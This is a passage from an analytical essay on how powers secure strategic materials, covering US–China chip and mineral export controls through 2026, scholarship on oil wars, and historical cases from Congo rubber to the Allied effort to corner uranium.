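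Washington in effect traded policy concessions for access to minerals. The negotiators at Busan were not bargaining over the price of dysprosium, which American buyers could easily have afforded. A bloc that depends on a cheap but irreplaceable input may find that the seller wants something other than money.

### American controls on chips and tools

The American controls began on 7 October 2022. They stopped sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the tools for making advanced ones, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. Tighter rules followed a year later. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, states in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim is to restrict China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its military. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block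 China from indirect access* (2026) describes a broader aim of keeping an edge over China in AI. Chinese officials have said all along that the purpose is to hold their country back.

The United States attached no demand to these controls. It wanted China not to have the chips, so China could not have regained access by changing a policy. Under the working definition used here, the controls were therefore denial, not coercion, although they certainly left China worse off than its recent dealings had led it to expect. They also do not fit on the ladder of acquisition, because the United States was not trying to acquire anything.

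China escaped the US controls partly by buying what they still allowed. Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips to get under the 2022 limits and sold the result to China as the A800 and H800. The 2023 rule banned those, so Nvidia designed the weaker H20. Chinese fabs also stocked up on chipmaking tools. The industry association SEMI put China's spending on chipmaking equipment at $28bn in 2022 and about $50bn in 2024, so foreign toolmakers as a group sold more to China after the controls than before. In May 2024 Beijing also set up a chip investment fund of 344bn yuan, about $47bn. Some of this investment would have happened anyway, but the controls meant that a company like SMIC had to buy Chinese tools to survive.

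The United States has used coercion mainly on third parties. Its controls on chipmaking tools would have achieved little if ASML and Tokyo Electron had kept selling everything to China, so Washington pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports, which both did in 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) then extended American authority over foreign-made tools but exempted countries with similar controls. Allies could pass such controls themselves or have Washington apply American law to their companies. This is hard bargaining backed by a threat, which puts it on the third or fourth rung. The Dutch and Japanese governments may also have shared some of the American worries, so not all of their agreement was necessarily a concession. Bills now in the Senate would compel them to match the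 American restrictions fully.

The most ambitious American plan was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required licences to export AI chips almost anywhere, with easy access for close allies and quotas for most other countries. It also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced within months that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reports that in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

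### Selling the chips after all

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. After the Busan summit Trump also allowed sales of the much more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for such chips with case-by-case review. Chips going from Taiwan to China had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

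Critics in Congress object that if a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, a 25 per cent tariff does not make it safe. This is a good objection to collecting the revenue, but a weaker one to the sale itself. Lutnick defended the H20 decision by saying that Chinese developers should get "addicted to the American technology stack". The hegemon in Clayton and colleagues' model does something similar when it subsidises exports to keep its customers dependent.

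The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's televised remark offended Chinese officials and contributed to their decision to discourage purchases of the H20. Beijing later restricted imports of the H200 too. AsiaOne reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, and that several large internet companies each got about 10,000 chips. But in early November 2026 around 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong because China would not let them in. Nvidia sold $2.4bn worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

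Beijing turned away chips that its own AI companies wanted while they were short of computing power. The most natural explanation is that it accepted slower AI development now to develop a domestic industry that no foreign government can cut off. China may also have been confident of getting American computing power in other ways. Either way, China had learned from four years of controls to avoid depending on American chips, and the offer to sell them did not restore that dependence.

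### Closing the back door

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia. Washington and Nvidia have both taken steps to close off this route in 2026:

- On 31 May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the licence requirement follows a company's headquarters. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence wherever it is.
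- In early November Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. This was a company's rule, though Nvidia was under heavy political pressure over diverted chips.
- On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a 132-page rule on remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify their end users, and need a licence to offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power.

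The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Online retailers and social media companies are exempt.

For China the rule is a further denial, but for a Malaysian data centre it is a threat to withhold trade, the fourth rung. The operator can give up its Chinese customers or risk losing its supply of American chips. Most operators will presumably comply, since no other source can supply comparable chips at that scale. It is too early for figures on how the rule has affected prices or investment.

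Trump left for China on the day the rule appeared, and The Korea Times notes that he often makes threats over technology before such meetings. ABC News reported that he also suggested Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, Washington now tightens or loosens the controls depending on the state of the trade talks, and their strictness is a poor guide to how dangerous it thinks the chips are.

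### What the truce suspends

Negotiators met in New York and Washington in September 2026 and extended the truce by two months. In early December the position is as follows:

- China's October 2025 controls are on hold until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). This includes the claim over foreign-made goods.
- China has suspended its ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November. Exporters must still apply for a licence, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) makes clear. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for 11 companies on a separate blacklist.
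- The American Affiliates Rule is on hold until 10 January, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).
- The second clause of Announcement 46, the near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, is on hold until 27 January. So are the stricter checks on graphite.

Many of these controls remain in force. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that China still bans dual-use exports to American military users. China also still requires licences to export seven rare earths, under rules from April 2025, and gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, under earlier ones. An American company can buy Chinese gallium again, but only if Beijing approves each export or grants a broader licence, which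 it can withdraw. The United States still controls exports of the best AI chips and chipmaking tools, and the truce does not cover the November rule.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry institute, told Global Times that the latest suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility". Two-month extensions also maintain the threat of controls, and Washington has used such extensions too. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November without settling the disputes over chips and export controls. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in a year.

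The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told Ganglani that talks on a further extension could continue until the January deadline. Combs expects Beijing to tighten and loosen its restrictions as relations change, but he does not expect it to give up the licence requirement itself.

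## Do states go to war to obtain resources?

China and the United States have used licences, bans and tariffs in their disputes over minerals and chips, but neither has sent soldiers to seize a refinery or a chip factory. Research on whether states fight for resources deals mostly with oil, which is the most valuable traded commodity and which modern armies cannot move without. The findings therefore need some adjustment before they apply to minerals such as gallium.

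Emily Meierding, a political scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argues that states do not start major wars to get oil. Rosemary Kelanic, in her book *Black Gold and Blackmail*, argues that great powers sometimes conquer the places their oil comes from because they fear losing it in wartime. *Roundtable 13-4* (Karam, Ashford and colleagues, 2021) contains four specialists' reviews of Kelanic's book and Meierding's, with replies from both writers.

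### Meierding's case against oil wars

In *The Oil Wars Myth*, Meierding (2021) defines a classic oil war as a severe armed conflict between states, driven largely by the desire to obtain petroleum. She began with more than 600 militarised disputes from 1912 to 2010, ranging from brief border violations to the world wars. Of these, 180 concerned territory that contained, or was thought to contain, oil or gas (Meierding, 2020, *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*). She sorted the 180 by what the governments wanted and found that none was a classic oil war.

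| Category | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Red herring | Fighting in oil territory for other reasons | Over 85%, including the Iran–Iraq War |
| Oil spat | Minor, mostly bloodless clash over oil | Fewer than 20, such as China and Vietnam's |
| Oil campaign | Attack on oil fields during a war that began for other reasons | Britain in Mosul, 1918; Germany in the Caucasus and Japan in the Dutch East Indies, 1941–42 |
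| Oil gambit | Severe conflict to seize oil for a wider political purpose | Iraq in Kuwait, 1990 |
| Classic oil war | Severe conflict driven largely by the desire for oil | None |

Bolivia and Paraguay fought the Chaco War of 1932–35 over national pride and earlier territorial losses. Meierding explains in an article for Good Authority that both countries knew they were unlikely to find oil in the Chaco region. The war became known as an oil war after it had stalled, when leaders wanted to blame foreign oil companies for it.

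Four obstacles make conquered oil worth much less than oil at home, in her account:

- Invasion: fighting damages wells and pipelines, and the defenders may wreck them on purpose.
- Occupation: extracting oil takes years, so the conqueror has to hold the ground while local people attack its installations and staff.
- International response: other governments may impose sanctions or send armies, partly because they don't want one state to control too much of the world's oil.
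- Investment: many producers rely on foreign companies for money and engineers, and those companies avoid occupied fields.

A state that wants oil can usually buy it. The United States considered seizing Middle Eastern oil fields in 1975, after prices soared, but decided the costs were too high.

Peter Liberman's 1996 book *Does Conquest Pay?* challenged the view that conquest is unprofitable, arguing that ruthless occupiers had managed to exploit modern industrial economies. The four obstacles raise the cost of conquest by an amount that depends on who is invading whom.

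Meierding acknowledges in the conclusion to her book, *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, that gold, spices, salt and iron provoked imperial adventures between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. Oil did not become valuable enough to fight over until around 1912. By then nationalism had made conquered populations harder to rule, and norms against plunder were emerging. The oil industry also needed expensive, fragile equipment and much foreign capital.

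### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

By 1941 Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China for four years, and it bought around four-fifths of its oil from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended the oil sales. It wanted Japan to withdraw from China before sales resumed. The foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, called this "tantamount to telling us to commit suicide". Japan had perhaps two years' worth of oil in storage. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and the European colonies in South-East Asia, and by March 1942 it held the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

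Meierding classes Japan's attack on the East Indies as an oil campaign. Japan needed oil to keep fighting in China, and it attacked only after other ways of getting enough had failed. The historian Anand Toprani, one of the reviewers, adds that historians of Imperial Japan would now describe Pearl Harbor as a desperate attempt to keep what Japan had taken in China since 1931, and that none would call it the start of an oil war.

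Jeff Colgan, a political scientist who also reviewed the book, finds the classification unpersuasive because the attack brought new countries into the conflict and enormously increased its scale. He also notes that the invasion fits Meierding's opening definition, which covers severe conflicts "in which participants fight to obtain petroleum resources". In her reply, Meierding concedes that the wording could cover campaigns, but says that her question is why wars start.

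Oil helps explain why Japan's war in China spread across the Pacific in December 1941, but not why Japan was in China. The embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed and had to choose between giving up the territory it had conquered and seizing more. A government that cuts off a rival's supply of something essential similarly risks provoking a war, even if the rival would have preferred to keep buying.

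Japan's conquest ran into much the same obstacles that Meierding describes. Dutch crews wrecked many of the installations. Japan repaired them, and in 1943 the fields produced roughly three-quarters of their pre-war output. But less than a third of that oil reached Japan, partly because the fleet burned some of it locally and American submarines were sinking the tankers. By 1945 imports had practically stopped.

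### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 owing about $80bn, and oil supplied 95 per cent of its revenue, according to Freij. It was exporting nearly 3 million barrels a day, so each $1 fall in the price of a barrel cost it about $1bn a year. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates pushed the price down by pumping more than their quotas in OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and refused to cancel Iraq's war debts. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990.

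Meierding agrees that Saddam Hussein wanted to escape an economic crisis. But she argues from his regime's records, which American forces captured in 2003, that his main motive for invading Kuwait was fear of the United States. He believed that Washington was trying to overthrow him and had told Kuwait to overproduce oil. He expected the Americans to try to drive him out of Kuwait, but thought that his regime would collapse if he did nothing. His deputy Tariq Aziz said after the war that the choice was to be "hit inside your house and destroyed" or to go outside and attack.

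*The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (2023) also rejects the idea that Saddam invaded simply to seize oil. It finds that he expected the Soviet Union's retreat to leave American power unchecked for about five years, until Japan and Germany restored a balance, and that he feared what the United States and Israel would do in the meantime.

Two of the reviewers doubt that this means the invasion of Kuwait wasn't an oil war. Emma Ashford, then at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, writes that Meierding distinguishes it from a classic oil war only by the motives and caution of Iraq's leaders. Colgan says that all wars have several causes and that Saddam strongly wanted Kuwait's fields. He adds that Iraqi troops entered Saudi Arabia in search of more oil. Meierding's case is stronger on this point, because the troops went to the town of Khafji, over forty miles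 from the nearest Saudi oil field, to draw the American-led coalition into a ground war.

Meierding acknowledges that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait may be the one exception to her finding. She seems right to concede this, since Saddam responded to the threat he perceived by taking another country's oil. A state that seizes oil because it needs the money to survive is still fighting for oil in the ordinary sense.

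Iraq had plenty of oil when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. As Toprani notes, it wanted higher revenue and less oil on the market. Iraq was a producer attacking a competitor that kept prices low, which is a different danger from a manufacturer running out of an input. The coalition drove Iraq out within seven months, and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells.

### Does the definition do too much of the work?

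Meierding reaches zero classic oil wars partly by sorting the awkward cases into other categories. Ashford complains that she "caveats" them away, when she could have just said that oil grabs are exceptionally rare. Colgan similarly distinguishes a restrained claim, that people overstate how willing states are to fight for oil, from an unrestrained one, that oil competition hardly threatens international security. The restrained claim holds under any reasonable definition, because even if every campaign and gambit in the table counted as an oil war, there would be only four in almost a century. The unrestrained claim is harder to defend because two of those four were major parts of the Second World War.

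Meierding replies that the distinction matters because, if oil only affects how existing wars develop, governments that want to prevent wars should concentrate on what starts them. This is a fair point about the causes of war, but a country with oil fields near somebody else's war may still be attacked for its oil.

Requiring a conflict to be severe is a bigger problem when the aggressor is dominant, because a very strong state may be able to seize a resource whose owner sees no point in resisting. Ashford observes that British naval strength, in an age of colonies, let Britain take direct control of Mesopotamia's oil without a major conflict. Counting only severe wars would miss such seizures, which are the ones a dominant bloc would find easiest.

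Japan, Germany and Iraq are also poor models for a dominant bloc, because each believed it was fighting for survival against stronger enemies. Their behaviour shows what desperate governments will risk, but it is much weaker evidence of how a confident government would act.

Kelanic's theory is more useful for predicting when a state will resort to force. She argues that this depends on how much more oil a country consumes than it produces and how easily an enemy could interrupt its imports. As the danger grows, a government moves from self-sufficiency, to protecting or installing friendly governments in oil-producing countries, to conquest. Nazi Germany concentrated on synthetic fuel before the war, then relied on Romania, and finally invaded the Soviet Union and tried to capture its oil fields. Toprani objects that states often pursue several of these strategies at once. Kelanic answers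 that her theory predicts the most extreme measure a government will take, and that the government may keep using the milder ones.

Ashford points to a distinction in Kelanic's work between vulnerability to high prices and vulnerability to losing supply. In peacetime, buyers can overcome most shortages by paying more, but in wartime an army that cannot get fuel at any price may be unable to fight.

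### Clashes where oil lies near a border

Case studies depend on judgments about what leaders wanted. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, instead measured how far each country's oil lay from its neighbours. An invading army can reach a field near the border more easily than one deep inside the country, so if states fight for oil, they should clash more often when it lies near a border.

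In a simple model, two countries share a border, and war moves it by a random distance. If one country has an oil field just behind the border, even a small shift in the neighbour's favour transfers the field. This gives the neighbour a strong reason to attack, which outweighs the owner's greater reluctance to fight. When both countries have oil at similar distances from the border, each has something to lose as well as gain, so conflict is less likely than when one country's field is closer to the border.

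The data cover 606 pairs of countries that share a border or lie within 400 miles of each other by sea, for the years 1946 to 2008. The main outcome is whether the two countries in a pair used armed force against each other in a given year. The estimates control for wealth, military strength, democracy, trade and alliances, and for the possibility that some countries are more belligerent than others.

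When only one country in a pair had oil, and it lay very near the border, conflict was three to four times as likely as when neither had any. When the oil was very far from the border, the risk was not significantly higher than for a pair with no oil. Weapons bought with oil money can't easily explain this pattern, because the money is the same wherever the field is.

The result holds when the analysis includes only pairs of countries where oil was discovered after the border was set. Caselli and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the same two countries became more hostile after a discovery. The effect was mostly in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, because there were too few discoveries. Some pairs with oil near the border may therefore have other lasting reasons to quarrel.

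The study also does not show that oil causes many wars. Wars, defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, made up 0.4 per cent of the observations, and lesser uses of force made up 5.2 per cent. About 93 per cent of the clashes were therefore below the level of war, so the findings mainly concern incidents that Meierding would call spats or red herrings. They suggest that she is too quick to dismiss oil's role in the red herrings, because if oil played no part in them, its distance from the border should matter much less. However, she allows that oil may be a marginal cause, and a marginal effect across many clashes could produce a pattern like this one.

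### Other paths from oil to war

*Fueling the Fire*, a 2013 article by Colgan, describes eight ways oil can lead to war, and seizing oil fields is only one of them. Oil money can free an aggressive leader from domestic constraints, which Colgan calls petro-aggression. It can also pay for rebels abroad. States may fight over shipping lanes and pipelines, or to stop a rival from dominating the market, as the American-led coalition did in 1991. Foreigners can get drawn into civil wars in oil-producing countries, and foreign oil workers can create grievances that extremists exploit. Oil can also make governments less willing to cooperate against an aggressor. Colgan linked a quarter to a half of interstate wars since 1973 to at least one of these mechanisms.

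Researchers studied 69 countries that had civil wars between 1945 and 1999 to test whether the need for oil leads states to intervene in such wars. Outsiders intervened in about two-thirds of the wars. CleanTechnica's *Military Interventions Dominated By Need For Oil* (2015) reports the researchers' conclusion that the interveners' need for oil mattered more than historical, geographical or ethnic ties. *Oil and Military Intervention*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), reports that the interveners were often oil importers and that oil producers seldom intervened.

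An oil importer that helps a friendly government win a civil war gains a grateful seller, or at least keeps an existing one, without taking any oil fields. A bloc worried about its supply of cobalt or tantalum would probably find it cheaper to back one side in a fragile mining country than to annex the mines, and a count of resource conquests would not include that intervention.

### Conquest since 1945

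States still take territory. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) defends the usual view that conquest fell sharply after the Second World War because of a norm against it. Altman (2020) collected more complete data for *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* and found that this holds for attempts to conquer whole states, but much less for attempts to take parts of them. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was unusual because it aimed at an entire country.

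Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, states have more often seized a small, lightly defended area and tried to avoid a war over it, as Russia did in Crimea in 2014. Dan Altman counted 112 such seizures since 1918, compared with 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat made a state give up territory.

Few of these seizures seem to have been about resources. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) find that the material value of disputed land mostly cannot explain attempts since 1945 to conquer it. They suggest that officers often seize territory "to be seen seizing it", because boldness helps their careers.

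This supports Meierding on motives but complicates her argument about costs, because quickly seizing a small area may avoid most of the fighting. Altman thinks the danger of provoking a war restrains states more than any objection to changing borders does. If he is right, a bloc so strong that nobody would dare to fight back would be much less restrained.

### When scarcity makes war more attractive

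In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars*, Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues (2011) ask whether war becomes more tempting as a resource runs out. Their model has a seller with a limited stock of the resource and a buyer with none. In each period the buyer decides how much to spend on arms and whether to invade. An invasion captures part of the remaining stock and destroys the rest, and a better-armed buyer captures more.

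The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. It is a different measure from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose a mine sells 100 tons a year at $1m a ton, and then its output halves:

- If the elasticity is 0.5, the price quadruples to $4m and the remaining 50 tons are worth $200m, twice as much as the original 100.
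- If the elasticity is 2, the price rises only to about $1.4m and the remaining 50 tons are worth about $71m.

When demand for a resource is inelastic (an elasticity below 1), the remaining stock becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer, so the buyer arms more heavily and has more reason to attack. When demand is elastic, the incentive to attack declines. The paper cites estimates of the demand elasticity for oil of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run and somewhat higher, but still below 1, in the long run.

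Competition among sellers can make war more likely. Each mining company is too small to affect the chance of war, so it ignores the effect of its own sales on scarcity. If the companies expect an invasion, they sell faster, before they lose their deposits, which brings scarcity and war closer. Acemoglu and colleagues call this the "unraveling of peace". If the buyer is strong enough and there is no limit on the speed of extraction, war breaks out at once.

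A government that controls the sales can sometimes prevent this by slowing extraction and offering terms the buyer prefers to war. But it cannot bind itself to offer good terms in future, so the buyer has to stay armed to keep getting them. The seller indirectly pays for those arms through its lower prices. If staying armed indefinitely costs more than a single war, government control can cause a war that a competitive market would have avoided.

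Their main modern example is the War of the Pacific (1879–84), in which Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over deserts rich in nitrates, used for fertiliser and explosives. Demand appears to have been inelastic, since British farmers kept buying nitrates at higher prices. Bolivia and Chile had agreed in 1866 to share the revenue from guano, another fertiliser, and in 1872 they planned to regulate the industry together. That cooperation broke down, and war followed after Bolivia broke a treaty promise by taxing a Chilean nitrate company. Chile won the deposits, and its national revenue rose from 15 million pesos in 1880 to 60 million in 1890.

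The War of the Pacific is probably a better example of a resource war than anything in Meierding's data, which begin in 1912 and cover only oil and gas. It also shows that a conquered resource can lose its value. German chemists learned to make nitrogen compounds from air shortly before the First World War, and Chile's nitrate industry collapsed between the world wars.

### From oil to minerals

Most minerals that chipmakers need are worth too little to make conquest profitable. Kuwait produced at least 1.5 million barrels of oil a day in early 1990, worth about $10bn a year at the prices of the time. The world's primary gallium output in 2025 was worth about a twentieth of that. Copper is an exception, since annual world output is worth well over $200bn, but so many countries mine it that a buyer has little reason to attack any one of them.

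A state that feared for its factories or weapons could still have a motive for war, because losing a cheap input can stop expensive production. It would be acting more from fear of shortage, like Japan in 1941, than to exploit an opportunity, like Chile in 1879. But a buyer can prepare for a shortage far more easily than Japan could. Ten years' supply of gallium metal for American companies, at their 2025 rate of use, would cost about $110m and fill roughly 32 cubic metres, the volume of a small room. Buying that much at once would push up the price, and an exporter that licenses every shipment could refuse. Even so, no country could store ten years' supply of oil so cheaply. Helium is harder to store than gallium because it leaks and boils away.

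Storage also weakens the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, who assume that buyers must use the resource as soon as the seller extracts it. A buyer that can stockpile many years' supply has less reason to worry about the seller's future terms. Their other main assumption, a fixed stock that runs down, fits gallium badly because refiners could recover far more of it than they do. Demand for such metals may be very inelastic for a year or two, but the scarcity comes from a shortage of refineries or from an export ban, so it can end without a war.

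Because refining is concentrated, an invader that captures only a mine may still have to send the ore to the country that dominates refining. A captured refinery would need skilled staff, electricity, chemicals and a steady supply of ore, and its owners could disable it before they left. Building a new gallium plant would be much cheaper than almost any invasion. Seizure might not save much time either, since Japan took more than a year to restore most of the output of the oil fields it captured.

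Meierding's conditions for an oil gambit include a neighbour the aggressor can defeat, but most of the refineries an American-led bloc would want are in China, which has nuclear weapons. Mines in weaker countries are easier targets for either bloc, though China could make more use of the ore.

The most valuable stage of the supply chain that China lacks is chipmaking at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. These fabs would be even harder to capture in working order than an oil field, because they depend on foreign tools, parts and software as well as on their own engineers. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, so Meierding would presumably not classify a war there as a classic war for chips. The fabs could still affect when such a war started and what each side tried to capture or destroy.

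## How did earlier dominant powers obtain strategic materials?

Wars over resources are rare, but a powerful state can also get what it wants by organising a coup, cutting off a supplier's oil or forcing villagers to work, and a list of wars may omit these. Six episodes between 1879 and 1975 give an idea of how often stronger parties mistreated the owners of rubber, nitrates, tungsten, uranium and oil, and how badly. The uranium case is the most useful because the United States and Britain tried to control the world's supply mainly by buying it.

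### Kelanic's three strategies

In *Black Gold and Blackmail*, Kelanic ranks by cost and risk the ways great powers protect their oil supply. The ranking runs from self-sufficiency, through indirect control (keeping the oil in friendly hands, for example through an alliance), to direct control, or conquest. She tests the theory on 13 cases from Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan, according to a review from PRIO.

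How far a state goes to secure oil depends on how much it lacks and how easily an enemy could stop its imports, in practice by blockade. Kelanic thinks embargoes are less dangerous because a buyer can usually find another seller on the world market, whereas a blockade stops shipments from every seller. Only a state with a large shortfall and easily blocked imports resorts to conquest, as Japan did in 1941.

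A dominant power usually controls the sea, so on this theory it should seldom need more than indirect control, while the weaker bloc has more reason to conquer. Kelanic expected China to become more vulnerable for decades, though the country's rapid switch to electric cars has since made that less certain.

For minerals, the theory should give less weight to naval blockades and possibly more to refusals to sell. One cargo plane could carry the 19 tons of gallium that American companies use in a year, and a buyer has few alternatives when one country makes 99 per cent of the supply.

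The reviewers in Karam and colleagues raise other difficulties. Jeff Colgan thinks the theory should make room for ideas, because governments' attitudes to owning an empire changed so much over the twentieth century. Emma Ashford complains that the book barely covers the years after 1973, by which time producing countries had taken over much of their oil. Kelanic agrees that later cases would have helped, but points out that governments are slow to release the documents. Her theory is also about the fear of being cut off, so it explains little about rulers who want to get rich, which is mostly what drove the two earliest cases.

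### Rubber from the Congo Free State

By 1885 the leading powers had recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal ruler of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. His agents had collected hundreds of treaties from chiefs, most of whom could not read them. He then declared that the state owned all land villagers were not visibly living on or farming, which gave him the wild rubber in the forests.

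Demand for rubber soared in the 1890s, when bicycles and then cars needed tyres. In the Congo Free State, King Leopold II's officials and the companies he licensed set each village a quota. Soldiers held women hostage until the men delivered the rubber, and killed or mutilated people in villages that resisted or fell short. In 1897 one of the companies, ABIR, spent 1.35 francs a kilogram collecting rubber and shipping it to Antwerp, where it could sell for up to 10 francs. Estimates of the population loss from killing, hunger, disease and falling births go as high as ten million, but they are uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand.

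Edmund Morel, a shipping clerk, helped expose the system through trade records. He noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and left carrying mainly guns and ammunition. If nothing of value was going to the Congolese, they could not be selling the rubber. Campaigns by Morel and others forced Leopold to hand the colony to the Belgian state in 1908, although Big Think notes that the exploitation continued under Belgian rule.

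Belgian factories could have bought rubber from Brazil. Leopold was a minor monarch in Europe, but he had nearly absolute power over the Congolese, and recognition by larger states protected him from rivals.

### Chile and the nitrate fields

Chile fought the War of the Pacific over profits, not a shortage of fertiliser. Its companies were already mining nitrates in Bolivia's coastal desert, and a new Bolivian tax threatened their earnings. In February 1879 Chilean troops landed at Antofagasta on the day Bolivia was due to auction off the property of a company that had refused to pay. Peru had a secret alliance with Bolivia and was soon at war too. Chile took the Peruvian nitrate province of Tarapacá and Bolivia's entire coast, which Bolivia has never recovered.

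Chile bore the cost of the war but paid the losers nothing for the nitrates. It then let private owners run the industry and taxed their exports, and by 1890 this tax brought in about half of government revenue. Many of the owners were British. Peru had nationalised its nitrate works in the 1870s and given the former owners certificates, and the speculator John Thomas North bought many of these cheaply during the war. Chile then recognised the certificate holders as the owners of the works.

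The American secretary of state, James Blaine, called the War of the Pacific an English war on Peru with Chile as the instrument. Historians have found little evidence that the British government planned or wanted the war. Britain was the dominant power of the time and a major buyer of nitrates, and it could trade with whichever government held the desert where they were mined.

### Tungsten from Spain and Portugal

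Germany needed tungsten for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. After its invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 closed the overland route from Asia, its main remaining suppliers were neutral Portugal and Spain. The Allied navies could not stop ore that crossed France by rail, so Britain and the United States bought as much of it as they could. They had some use for the metal themselves, but they paid wartime prices mainly to keep it from Germany, a practice called preclusive buying.

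The price of tungsten ore in Portugal rose about fivefold between August 1940 and late 1941, and Spanish prices climbed even further. Britain paid Portugal largely with credit in London, so Portugal, though poorer, was in effect lending Britain money. High prices also drew thousands of people into the hills to dig for ore, and some of what they found went to Germany. Preclusive buying works badly when high prices quickly increase supply. It would be easier with a by-product metal, at least until producers installed more recovery equipment.

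In January 1944 the United States stopped oil shipments to Spain, which had hardly any other source. In May Spain agreed to cut its tungsten exports to Germany to no more than 40 tons a month, and the oil shipments resumed. Portugal banned all tungsten exports in June, under heavy Allied pressure. The Allies had begun by buying the ore openly, which they could easily afford, but they turned to an embargo because money alone had not stopped the two governments from selling to Germany.

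### The attempt to corner uranium

Before 1939 uranium was used mainly to colour pottery and glass, and companies mined the ore for its radium. The richest mine was Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, where some ore was 65 per cent uranium oxide. Its owner, Union Minière, closed it in 1937 because the company already had thirty years' supply. When Germany occupied Belgium in 1940, it captured 3,500 tons of Congolese ore (Big Think). Later that year Union Minière's director, Edgar Sengier, shipped about 1,250 tons from the Congo to a warehouse on Staten Island, New York.

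The US Army bought the Staten Island uranium ore in September 1942 for the Manhattan Project, which was developing the atomic bomb. It paid $1.60 per pound of oxide, including 60 cents for refining. Pottery makers had paid $2.05 for refined oxide the year before. The seller kept the valuable radium, but the Army's secrecy about the ore's use and its position as the single large buyer probably also helped hold the price down. By the end of 1946 the project had spent about $28m on uranium raw materials, out of a total budget of roughly $2bn.

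In June 1944 the American and British governments set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, around the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, chaired the trust. He wanted to secure a supply for the bomb and deny one to other countries, above all the Soviet Union. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how his staff searched tens of thousands of documents to locate deposits in more than fifty countries. The money passed through Groves's personal bank account to keep it from congressional scrutiny.

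The most important contract was with Belgium, whose capital the Allies had liberated only weeks before. The foreign minister, Spaak (1944), in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador*, accepted these terms on 26 September:

- Union Minière would deliver ore containing 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and the two buyers would help it get the materials to reopen the mine.
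- The buyers would have first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterwards.
- Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but could not use the ore for energy without American and British agreement.
- If the buyers used the ore for commercial energy, they would let Belgium take part on "equitable terms".

Belgium sold uranium ore and gave up the right to develop nuclear power on its own, in return for money and a promised share in an industry that did not yet exist.

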